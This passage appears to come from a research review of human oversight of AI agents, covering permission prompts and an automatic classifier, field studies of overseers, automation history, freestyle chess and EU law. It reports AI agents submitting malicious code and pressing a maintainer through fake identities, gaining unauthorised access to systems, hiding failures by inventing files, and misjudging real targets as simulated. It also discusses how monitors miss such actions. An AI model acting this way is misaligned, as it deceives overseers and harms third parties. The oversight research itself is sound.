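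Unlike the experiment, this involves real work and real damage, but it is weaker evidence about which method is safer. In the experiment, the person and the classifier judged the same commands. In the real sessions, users chose their own mode, and they may well choose manual approval when the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks each action by hand when a session involves production infrastructure. Anthropic recommends the same for high-stakes changes. If many users follow this advice, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if manual review is no worse.

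The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automatic ones. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 automatic ones would contain serious harm, and auto mode would look slightly worse. Anthropic did not publish how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so readers can't rule this out. The comparison could also be biased against auto mode, since careful people may prefer manual approval. The result is consistent with the experiment but adds little to it.

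### What the experiment left out

The testers were working on a stranger's project in a test environment, which gave them less reason to read a prompt than a developer whose database is at risk, so the rate in real work may be higher than 13.6%. But people who know they are being evaluated may try harder than usual. The testers' skill is also unclear, because Anthropic describes them as professional testers in its text but as developers in the caption of its chart, which Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on *Simon Willison's Weblog*.

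Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and its danger was obvious. Real agents often cause harm with commands that would be fine in another context, and the classifier does much worse on those. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an early version of auto mode on 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the limits of the job were not. The classifier missed 81% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of all actions that changed something were edits to project files, which it never reviewed. Among the actions it did review, it missed 70% of the excessive ones and blocked 32% of the legitimate ones. Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since then, and the test involved no people, so nobody knows whether people or the classifier would do better on such tasks today.

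Grigorev's lost database shows why they are hard. The classifier would not have seen the outdated state file either, because Anthropic withholds file contents from it to protect it from instructions planted by attackers. It might still have blocked the command as destructive, but Grigorev had just asked the agent to delete things, and the classifier's typical mistake is to treat a vague request as consent.

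Anthropic was also assessing its own product and had commercial reasons to prefer one result. It reports that among its business customers, people using auto mode complete about 25% more pieces of code for review. The research company recorded the testers' decisions, which makes the results more credible, but Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused during the experiment. It is therefore unclear how much of the classifier's advantage comes from being stricter in general. Willison, an independent developer, agreed that auto mode is better than constant clicking, but pointed out that it still let 11% of the commands through. He wanted more independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

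Anthropic compared its classifier only with people using the existing permission prompt. For the dispute about interfaces, the most important omission is a comparison with people using a better prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) explains the problem with showing people a command instead of its effects. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file. The paper attributes 31 of the 290 problem reports it studied to approval prompts that did not tell people enough to decide.

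Designers have several alternatives. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes tools that explain why a command is risky or show which lines of a file will change. Salerno and colleagues suggest that a prompt should state whether and how the user can undo the action. Yan's first group, who read a plain description of every action, stopped 60% of the excessive ones. They saw only 18 prompts about everyday matters, so this result is not directly comparable with the testers' 13.6%, but it suggests that people can catch more than the testers did. Not every alternative helps. Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the assistant's requests, and only 40% of the excessive actions were stopped.

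A better prompt would have to help people catch six and a half times as many blatant commands to compete with the classifier. It could more realistically help with the commands that the classifier lets through. If it raised people's catch rate on those from 5% to 50%, people and the classifier together would stop about 995 of the 1,053 commands, or 94%. Designers would still have to find a way to show people the doubtful cases without showing them every command.

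### What the case suggests about timing

People who favour waiting can point out that auto mode became the default less than five months after its first release. A researcher who had begun a year-long study of permission prompts in March would have lost most of the audience for it before the halfway point. Something similar happened to Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed developers between June and August and published in October. Users were also moving away from permission prompts. According to Vorwerck, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro had started building his own automatic reviewer before Anthropic released one, and dropped it when auto mode arrived. The experiment also gives little reason to think that a person reading each command will ever again be the main safeguard in this product.

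The case for starting now rests on the same experiment. Anthropic knew about approval fatigue within weeks of the launch, but the approval rate alone could not show whether people were missing anything. Finding out required planting a command and counting who noticed it. This did not need a more capable model, so somebody could have done it far earlier, while every user still depended on the prompts. Two hundred testers, rather than 1,053, would have been more than enough to reveal the failure, since a result of 13.6% would still have had a margin of error of only about five percentage points.

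Anthropic built auto mode after seeing the approval rate, not because of the study. But the company had conceded in March that its classifier might be worse than a careful person. Research on the old interface showed how careful people really were, which Anthropic needed to know before imposing the classifier on everyone.

Some findings about the old prompts also apply to the classifier that replaced them. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because people often approve out of habit or haste. The classifier makes a similar mistake when it treats an earlier approval as consent to a new action. A designer who had already studied habitual approval would have had reason to check the classifier for this mistake.

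A small study can keep up with a product that changes this fast. Yan recruited participants over two days in August, without institutional funding, and published the results that month. The natural subject for a study of that size is now plan review. Under the current settings, a user who approves a plan can let the agent carry it out in auto mode, so the plan may be the last thing a person reads before the work is finished. Researchers could plant a harmful step in an otherwise sensible plan and count how many people object to that step, as well as how many reject the plan.

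## Field studies of people who oversee AI at work

If people read nothing after an agent's plan until the agent finishes its work, oversight depends heavily on how they use that plan. Experiments are a poor way to study this because the experimenter decides what participants check. Interviews and observation show what people choose to check, but seldom how many errors they miss as a result.

### How developers check an agent's work

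Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve used coding agents every day, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. The interviewers asked the developers what they did before, during and after an agent's run, without defining oversight for them.

Developers put in most of their effort before and after the agent ran. They drafted plans with it and split jobs into pieces small enough to test separately. When the agent repeatedly misunderstood a task, one developer wrote the crucial lines of code and let it do the rest. Hardly anyone watched the agent while it ran. Those who noticed trouble relied on indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One developer had found that an agent rarely recovered when corrected in the middle of a task, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Dhanorkar and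 colleagues suspect that people didn't watch because the tasks were small and finished quickly.

Reviewing the finished code was harder. Each time the agent fixed something, developers felt they had to reread all the code in case the fix had changed other parts. One spent a long time working out unfamiliar code just to change a font size. Developers relied on four shortcuts to get through the volume of code.

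Several of them judged the agent's work by its plan, and if the plan was good, they assumed the agent had followed it. One developer looked only at the plan and the result, and believed that everyone else did the same. This saves a lot of reading, but it can't reveal that an agent has departed from its plan. A test of plan review should therefore include sound plans that the agent fails to follow, as well as plans with a harmful step.

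Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to read the code. This is dangerous, since the silent defects in the laboratory study by Dissanayake and colleagues all passed the supplied checks. Another shortcut was to skim the agent's summary or the function names for anything odd.

The last shortcut was to trust the agent in areas the developer did not know well. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit". This case shows that a capability gap can occur in ordinary work. Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

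Not everyone worked this way all the time. One developer approved every line of code that would join a larger system, and another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues think the shortcuts are necessary because the systems produce more than people can read. They may be right, but nobody checked the developers' code for errors, so we can't tell from the interviews which shortcuts are safe.

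### The right number from the wrong method

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh that the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. A team there was testing how well coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex performed routine research tasks. Passi and Singh observed a case in which a common shortcut failed. The report covers the auditing of finished work, then monitoring, then steering.

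In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those figures across the group. Its result fell within the permitted margin, so the team initially counted it as a success. When they audited the steps, they found that the agent had represented the whole group with a single fly, which happened to be close to the average.

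Checking the result was not enough, because a bad method can still give the right answer. Suppose five flies speed up by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 millimetres per second when the light comes on, for an average of 6. An agent that looks only at the third fly also reports 6, so checking its answer would not reveal that it ignored the other four. The check would catch the same mistake in an agent that looks only at the fifth fly, because that agent would report 10.

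People monitoring an agent need a quick way to tell whether its work is still going well. For a task about walking, the lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, used a plot of a fly's left and right front legs. The two lines should rise and fall alternately, and if they don't, something has already gone wrong. But this check misses smaller errors. Python starts counting at zero and MATLAB, another programming language, starts at one, so an agent that passes data between them can shift every label by one video frame while the plot still looks plausible.

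The team also argued about how closely to steer the agent with prompts. A detailed prompt makes the agent less free to choose a bad method, but somebody has to know the method and write it down, which is part of the work the agent was meant to save. A short prompt leaves the choice of method to the agent. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the detailed prompt cost more to run.

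From such cases and earlier research, Passi and Singh derive four conditions for effective oversight:

- **Knowledge:** the overseer understands what the system can do and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation:** the overseer can see and interpret its steps and assumptions as well as its output.
- **Control:** the overseer can limit its tools, data and permitted actions.
- **Intervention:** the overseer can pause, correct or reverse its work in time.

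They think companies focus on intervention because a confirmation button is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. Grigorev, for instance, could stop his agent but could not see which state file it was about to use.

The conditions are a sensible checklist, but Passi and Singh did not test whether meeting them helps people catch more errors. The laboratory was also a favourable setting, because its team was there to study agents and had time to reconstruct a run that had apparently succeeded, which few people with a deadline would do. The list leaves out whether overseers want to do the job. Sterz and colleagues had included motivation in a similar list in 2024, and it turned out to matter a great deal to a group of university tutors.

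### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors for three months on a university statistics course in Germany. The 159 students could discuss exercises with an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to review at least five of the anonymised conversations a week and comment on how the assistant had behaved. A researcher attended the tutors' twelve weekly meetings, and the team also held two workshops and gave out four questionnaires.

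Eight tutors who each read five conversations a week would complete about 480 reviews in twelve weeks. The students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant. If each interaction was a separate conversation, the tutors would have read about a fifth of them.

Tutors found the amount of work bearable and could do it their own way, but they disliked its monotony and could not tell whether it achieved anything. One complained that it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students. In the ninth week, the researchers introduced a new version of the review screen and, at the same time, one update to the assistant. Tutors used the new screen for about three weeks.

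| Problem | What the researchers changed | What tutors reported |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive conversations | A filter for choosing which ones to review | More control and variety, though the work was still repetitive |
| Little contact with other tutors | A page for sharing and discussing conversations | A sense of community |
| Little contact with students | One-way messages to students | A more direct way to step in, but still little connection |
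| No visible effect of their comments | One update to the assistant based on the comments, and an inbox with replies to tutors | Some sense of progress, but continuing doubt that their comments mattered |
| No agreed standard for the assistant | Nothing aimed directly at this | Contradictory judgments and requests for guidance |

The first two problems eased because the screen had partly caused them. The last two came from how the university had organised the job. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the tutors' comments before letting them affect students, so apart from that single update the comments had no effect on the assistant that a better display could show. Tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do, and one noticed that they had criticised it for something in one conversation and for the opposite in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that someone responsible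 for the assistant has to set the standard, and that an interface can only show the standard and help people discuss it.

The lack of a standard also limits research with planted errors. An experimenter can plant a wrong formula in a statistics explanation, but can't plant a hint that gives away too much unless the course has decided how much a hint should reveal.

These results concern how the tutors felt about the work. The study did not measure whether they caught more bad answers with the new screen. Even the signs of improvement are mixed. Although the tutors had praised the sharing page, all but one rated the task as equally or less sociable afterwards. The researchers suggest that the page made tutors notice what had been missing, but a study of eight people over three weeks is too small and short to test this explanation.

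Participants in earlier design workshops were also confused about the overseer's role. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave 12 people with grading experience 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grading of 82 answers. Most started regrading every answer themselves, with less than 15 seconds for each, and became frustrated.

### A malicious contribution that a reviewer refused

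Unlike the tutors, who knew that they were overseeing an AI system, two people stopped an agent in July 2026 without knowing that it was an AI.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking exercise on several models. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

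Reuters (2026) traced what happened on the project's page. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, was looking for projects to contribute to when he came across the code and posted a warning. Two accounts, both run by the agent, replied, arguing in detail that he was wrong. He told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot, which supported his suspicion, and he stood by the warning. The maintainer then rejected the code.

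The agent argued for the code on the same page where people reviewed it. Reviewers on such sites often take a second contributor's agreement as independent support, but here that agreement came from the same agent. Showing an account's age, or whether anyone has verified its owner, might have helped. But Demir had no duty to review anything and found the code by chance, so the case is not evidence of how often reviewers would catch such an attempt.

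The agent's official overseers at AISI noticed later, on 28 July, when security staff detected unusual network traffic three days after the unauthorised actions began. The staff then stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI had not been observing the evaluation closely enough because it had no system for monitoring it live. It is now adding one, along with tighter limits on internet access. AISI writes in its report that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier" that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

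The test conditions were unusual. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off safety filters that normally apply, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to complete legitimately. AISI reports no clear sign of similar behaviour in ordinary use.

A later investigation suggests that reading the agent's reasoning would not have been a reliable safeguard. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. A person who reads in an action trace that the targets are simulated may be falsely reassured.

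### What small studies can establish

Only some of this evidence concerns agents in everyday use. The tutors oversaw a chat assistant, the biologists were running tests, and AISI's agents were in an exercise that reached the outside world. Only the developer study directly examined deployed agents, and it supports the claim that such agents already cause oversight problems. Experienced professionals were releasing code they had checked by methods known to miss errors, and at least one could not judge the programming language it was written in. Anthropic's approval figures and Grigorev's accident independently support the claim.

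A small sample usually reveals common habits. Suppose one developer in five has a habit and always mentions it when interviewed. The chance that at least one of 17 randomly chosen developers mentions it is 1 − 0.8¹⁷, or about 98%. For a habit that one in 50 has, the chance is 1 − 0.98¹⁷, or about 29%. Interviewing 17 developers will therefore reveal most widespread problems but miss most rare ones, including some that could do the most damage.

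These studies are much worse at showing how common a habit is. Dhanorkar and colleagues identify five of their 17 developers as relying heavily on the plan. Even if the sample had been random, that result would be compatible with anything from 13% to 53% of all developers, and it was not random. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, like the researchers, because developers elsewhere were reluctant to discuss confidential work. All were regular users who had agreed to talk about agents. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced people to have more trouble, which is plausible, but they did not interview any.

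Such findings are uncertain. In the 2026 survey by Salerno and colleagues, most respondents said they interrupt or redirect agents during the work, whereas the developers interviewed in 2025 rarely watched agents at all. Longer tasks may have changed people's habits. The questions also differed, so someone who steps in occasionally could report this in the survey and still tell an interviewer that they seldom monitor agents.

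The studies also confirm one another less than their agreement suggests, because they share an author. Passi co-wrote the developer study, *The Oversight Fallacy*, and the paper by Mitchell and colleagues that warns about people losing their place in the loop. Evidence from other teams would be more useful than another paper from the same group. It would be better still to run a field study in which researchers plant harmless errors in real work, with the employer's consent, and count how many people catch them.

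### Whether a more capable agent would remove the problems

Some of the developers' complaints were about faults in 2025 models. Their agents invented parts of programs that did not exist, lost track after half an hour and needed to be told which programming language to use. Newer models handle much longer tasks, so an interface built around these faults would already be less useful.

Relying on an agent's plan could become safer or more dangerous. If agents follow their plans more faithfully, fewer unintentional mistakes will get past developers who check only the plan. But checking the plan gives no protection against an agent that writes an acceptable one and deliberately does something else. Developers seldom watched agents work, which was acceptable because the tasks were short. That may change with longer tasks, because a mistake made early in a two-day job has far more time to spread.

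People will probably trust agents on unfamiliar tasks more often, since a more capable agent lets them take on work they know less about. The tutors would still lack a standard with any model, because the course has to decide what it wants from the assistant. Boredom is likely to get worse. If one conversation in ten contains a serious error, a tutor who reads five a week finds one about every two weeks. If the rate falls to one in 200, the tutor finds one about every 40 weeks, which is longer than the course. The students are better off, but the tutor has even less reason to think the reading is worthwhile.

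How common incidents like AISI's are with better models will depend on more than capability. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) discusses another case from 2026, in which OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Singh objects to saying the agents went rogue, because this draws attention away from OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible. AISI was similarly responsible for its open internet access, which no change to a review screen would have closed.

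Training may also help. When AISI (2026) replayed its scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5. They also described the scenario as a test more often, which makes it harder to know how they would behave if they believed the target was real.

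## What earlier automation shows about findings that last

Nobody can yet test how people will oversee the agents of a few years from now, but people have supervised several generations of other automated systems, from chemical plants to autopilots. If findings about one generation held for the next, findings about today's agents are more likely to last too.

### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of what goes wrong with automation is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Bainbridge, a psychologist in London who studied the operators of industrial plants.

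Designers automate because they consider people slow and unreliable. They automate what they can and leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks, mainly watching the system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner keeps overshooting it. After years of only watching, a formerly experienced operator may be a beginner again. The operator also takes over when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

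Taking over control also requires knowing what the process is doing. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone responding to an alarm has no time to do that.

Bainbridge also cites experiments from 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. She concluded that monitoring has to be left to an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

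Last, she points out that the company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet asks the operator to check its work. If the computer weighs more factors, and does so faster, the operator can't follow its decisions in real time and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. She calls this "an impossible task". It follows that the most reliable systems, which need human help least often, may need the most spending on training.

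The five-page paper argues from other people's studies and reports no experiment of its own. One of its warnings is still hard to test. The operators of the first automated plants had once run them by hand, and some people worried that the systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have. Software may now be in the same position. Most of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had learned to program before coding agents existed. To find out whether developers who have always had agents are worse at catching errors, the comparison needs measurements of those who learned without agents, taken while their skills are fresh. Researchers can't collect those measurements later, which is a reason to start now regardless of how any particular model behaves.

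### How the old findings have held up

The findings about attention have lasted well. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots failed to act on problems that the automation had missed, or followed faulty prompts without checking them. They made these errors around 55% of the time, even when the information they needed was in front of them. The article gives no sample size and no error rate for pilots working without the automation, so the figure shows that the problem existed but not how much of it the automation caused. The testers who approved Claude Code's permission prompts also caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

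These studies used different tasks and measures, so they can't show whether the effect grew or shrank between generations. But its direction stayed the same, and knowing that alone would have been useful. A reader of Bainbridge would have expected the approval fatigue that followed the release of Claude Code. Anthropic's eventual solution, an automatic classifier, also resembles hers. It doesn't answer her next question, which is who will notice when the classifier stops working properly.

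Findings about computer assistance were less stable, even within one generation. In one experiment she reviews, operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. In another, people did better by hand when they had one thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. Designers who treated either result as a general rule would have made the wrong choice for other systems.

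Some of her practical advice has survived. She suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, and according to the World Economic Forum article, pilots still have to fly regularly without the autopilot. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until the process is beyond control. The silent defects in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues were hard to catch for much the same reason.

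She also suggested that a display that is very easy to read might leave operators knowing less about the process, because people remember information better when they have had to think about it. This doubt applies directly to the new displays for agents, and a test lasting an hour or two can't settle it.

### From control rooms to AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". The more work people hand over, the less they practise the skills they need to judge it, and the more they approve out of habit.

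The paper cites evidence for several parts of this argument, including studies that link heavy AI use to weaker critical thinking and loss of skill. In one early study, people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions. The paper also cites the shortcuts that Dhanorkar and colleagues found among experienced developers. Most of this evidence concerns people who use AI to do a task, which is not quite the same as overseeing it. The paper cites no study that measured how well the same people caught an agent's errors before and after months of supervising one.

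The paper also suggests that AI systems could create a feedback loop that older machines could not. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how often users reject their work. A tired overseer approves quickly, particularly when an explanation is fluent. If developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These make overseers less careful, so their next approvals are less reliable.

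A small calculation shows what the loop would need. Suppose an agent can present its work in two ways. A candid plan describes sound work and mentions a doubt, while a smooth plan conceals a flaw. Alert reviewers approve 90% of candid plans and 40% of smooth ones. Tired reviewers approve only 70% of candid plans, because the doubt means more work for them, but 90% of smooth ones. If a share t of the reviews comes from tired people, the approval rates are:

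- candid plans: 0.9 − 0.2t
- smooth plans: 0.4 + 0.5t

Training on approvals favours the smooth plans once t is above 0.5 / 0.7, or about 71%. The numbers are invented, but they show that some tiredness is not enough. Either most reviews must be careless, or alert and tired reviewers must differ more. For the process to continue past one round, the smooth plans must also make people more careless than before.

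Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", and nobody they cite has observed all of it. They do have evidence for parts of it. Users prefer models that agree with them, and agents sometimes hide failures, for instance by inventing a file they could not find. A team could test the whole loop by collecting approvals from early and late in people's sessions, training one copy of a small model on each set, and comparing how many flawed plans from each copy fresh reviewers approve. Mitchell and colleagues suggest an easier check, tracking whether an agent's style changes as its overseer tires.

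It also suggests planting known errors in everyday work, so that a company can tell when a reviewer needs a break or more training. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers immediately which errors were planted might avoid this, but the idea would need to be tested.

### The objections and the replies

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine, they argue, returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while keeping track of a plan in progress. They add that agents are improving faster than cognitive scientists can study them, and that in one study, training models to reason better made them more likely to make up tools or misreport what a tool had done.

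This explains why adapting is harder, but not why it would fail. The raters in Google DeepMind's fact-checking project improved with practice. Most overseers, though, lack feedback. A developer who approves a bad command may not find out for weeks, if ever, and people can't learn from mistakes they don't know about. The finding about reasoning also concerns particular models, so it too could go out of date.

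The paper partly supports others' view that better explanations, logs and tools will be enough, since several of its own proposals are tools. But an explanation only helps someone who still has the attention and knowledge to question it, and no screen can shorten a shift or give a reviewer missing expertise. The German tutors' experience supports this, since no new screen could give them an agreed standard.

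The last objection is that alignment will make human oversight obsolete. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, while regulations and safety frameworks require oversight now. They also point out that training on human preferences only works if those preferences are a good guide to what deserves approval, which they doubt. Developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, and Mitchell and colleagues take this as a further sign that human correction is weakening. They are right, but this trend also weakens the feedback loop they describe, since approvals from tired reviewers can't distort training that doesn't use them.

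### When human help stopped mattering in chess

Chess provides the best historical argument for waiting. Computers could beat the world champion by 1997, but for years afterwards a person working with a chess program, or engine, was stronger than the engine alone. Players in "freestyle" tournaments could use any engines, databases and helpers. The results from 2005 to 2008 favoured teams of people and engines, according to *The Freestyle Battle 2014* by the tournament director Nickel (2014).

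The teams' lead over engines was already less clear than people remember. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 team performances from those years with about as many by engines, using a stronger engine from 2013 as the judge. Teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the judge's preferred moves, but they did slightly worse than the engines when measured by average error size.

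By 2014 the gap between teams and engines was small. After 18 of 29 rounds in that year's main event, teams led engines by 53.5 points to 42.5, with 59 of the 96 games drawn. The teams had scored 55.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 50% to 62%. They had also played White, which moves first, more often. With colours balanced, they would have scored about 54%.

People contributed by deciding which positions deserved longer analysis, comparing engines that disagreed, and choosing between moves that an engine rated as equal. But automation bias could keep them from contributing where they still had something to add. In one game that Nickel describes, Erdogan Günes could have won with a queen check, but several engines rated the position as a draw. He trusted them and settled for an equal endgame. When testers later ran the position, one engine needed 80 minutes to prefer the winning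 move.

Molina (2014), in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, listed five games in which a blunder had clearly changed the result. Three of the blunders were mouse slips or moves that a person had entered wrongly.

Three years later, the human contribution had almost vanished. In *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, Molina, posting as Ozymandias, calculated ratings late in the tournament, after correcting for results decided by slips and lost connections. An engine called Zor was 11 rating points ahead of the best regular team, an expected score of less than 52%. About 89% of games were draws. In the forum discussion *$20,000 ICUC*, Patrik Schoupal, one of the most successful team players, wrote that no human could suggest anything the engines had not already found. Molina thought teams were still slightly better, but by too little to be worth arguing about anymore.

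In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines, human help stayed useful for longer. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes a move he found in 2017 that was stronger than people or engines had recognized. He later won the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. An earlier champion had finished with twelve more wins than losses. Edwards attributes the change to engines that evaluate positions with neural networks, which became dominant within about two years.

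Ten players shared the title in the next final. According to Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, 126 of the 136 games were draws, and the other ten were wins only because a former champion died during the event. The organisers then could not find 17 qualified players who wanted to enter the following final.

People may still have had something to contribute despite the draws. If perfect play leads to a draw, as many players believe, even a brilliant adviser can't turn good moves into a win. Most work has no such limit. Still, a company that wanted good chess moves in 2025 would have had little reason to pay for a human partner.

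### What became of the players' skills and tools

In chess, automation changed which human skills mattered before it made human skill worthless. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, compared the same players in ordinary chess, chess played by teams of people and engines, and tournaments between engines that people had chosen and tuned. Once engines were involved, skill at choosing and working with them predicted who would win, and skill at ordinary chess no longer did. The two skills were unrelated or even negatively related. If that is also true of oversight, a company that picks its best programmers to supervise agents may be picking the wrong people.

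In chess, the tools lasted longer than the partnerships between people and engines. Players still use huge databases of openings and tables that give the correct result for every position with seven or fewer pieces. Owners of engines that played alone also prepared opening books, which are stored sets of first moves. Thomas Zipproth, who built one such book, reported in 2017 that most wins came from mistakes in opening books or from games against weak opponents. People had gone from choosing moves during the game to preparing the engine beforehand. Developers who plan with an agent and seldom watch it work have made a similar change, so research on plans and permission rules may stay useful longer than research on live monitoring.

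An interface designed for chess teams in 2005 would have been useful for roughly a decade. That is long enough to justify a year's work, though an interface for AI agents could become outdated much sooner.

A person working with a chess engine has a different role from someone overseeing an AI agent. The rules of chess define winning, and nobody has to worry that an engine is secretly trying to lose. An agent's overseer often has to decide what the result should be, and also has to watch for an agent that pursues something else. Chess is therefore evidence of how quickly people can stop being useful as a source of good moves, but it provides little evidence about whether they should keep the authority to set goals and stop the machine.

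### Where older machines are a poor guide

Operators of older machines usually knew more about the task than was built into the machine, including what the plant was for and which states were dangerous. Bainbridge described a partial exception, in which the computer made particular decisions better than the operator could. But somebody had specified how to make those decisions, so an engineer could explain the rules even if the operator could not keep up with them. No engineer wrote the rules by which a language model chooses its next command. An overseer who works in an unfamiliar programming language may understand neither the task nor the agent, and older research offers little guidance for that case.

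Earlier automation also did not produce arguments to persuade its operators. An autopilot could mislead a pilot by masking a fault, but it could not write an explanation of why the fault was harmless. When Sinan Can Demir questioned malicious code that an agent had submitted, the agent's replies made him doubt himself. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that agents' written reasoning may not reflect what drove their actions. The experiments on debate and displayed answers are a better guide to this kind of persuasion than control-room research.

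Both differences make oversight harder, so the old evidence that people are poor monitors probably still applies, but the old remedies need new tests. One remedy from 1983 may even have become more important. Bainbridge relayed a suggestion that a plant's most important readings should reach the operator over direct wires rather than through the computer. The person overseeing an agent often sees the agent's own summary, and sometimes also sees tests that the agent wrote. A log that the operating system records independently would be the closest equivalent to a direct wire, and Mitchell and colleagues also propose checking agents' summaries against raw logs.

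## What institutions have built and what they still lack

Somebody has to design and test a better plant alarm, and train the operators to use it, before the plant needs it. People who want to study AI oversight now rather than later expect laws, standards and professional habits to take just as much preparation. The most developed test of this claim is in the European Union, which passed a law requiring effective human oversight before anyone had agreed how to measure it, and postponed the requirement in 2026.

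### What European law asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for biometrics, hiring, education, migration and access to essential services, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider, meaning the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The law explicitly mentions interface tools as part of this. The system must enable its overseers to:

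- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The organisation that uses the system then has to assign oversight to people with enough competence, training and authority. In the Dagstuhl seminar report edited by Langer and colleagues, Lauber-Rönsberg points out that the Act gives few technical details, so the provider has to work out which measures are suitable. Private users have no oversight duty.

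Knowing about automation bias protects people only weakly against it. The freelancers in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues knew that the model was sometimes wrong, but they still became more confident in its wrong answers after researching them.

The law is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. If each person spots 60% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, together they spot 1 − 0.4² = 84%. The second person adds almost nothing if both tend to miss the same ones. A second overseer can also make the first less careful. Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring example with two designated overseers and found a risk that each would leave responsibility to the other.

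The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14 on human oversight, do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary of the amendment by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14.

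The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes it partly to the late arrival of technical standards. Because a company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the law, companies had been waiting for these standards so they would know what to build. Most of the dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026.

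| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asks for standards on high-risk AI |
| April 2025 | The standards bodies miss the first deadline |
| August 2025 | They miss the second deadline |
| August 2026 | A draft standard on human oversight opens for comment |
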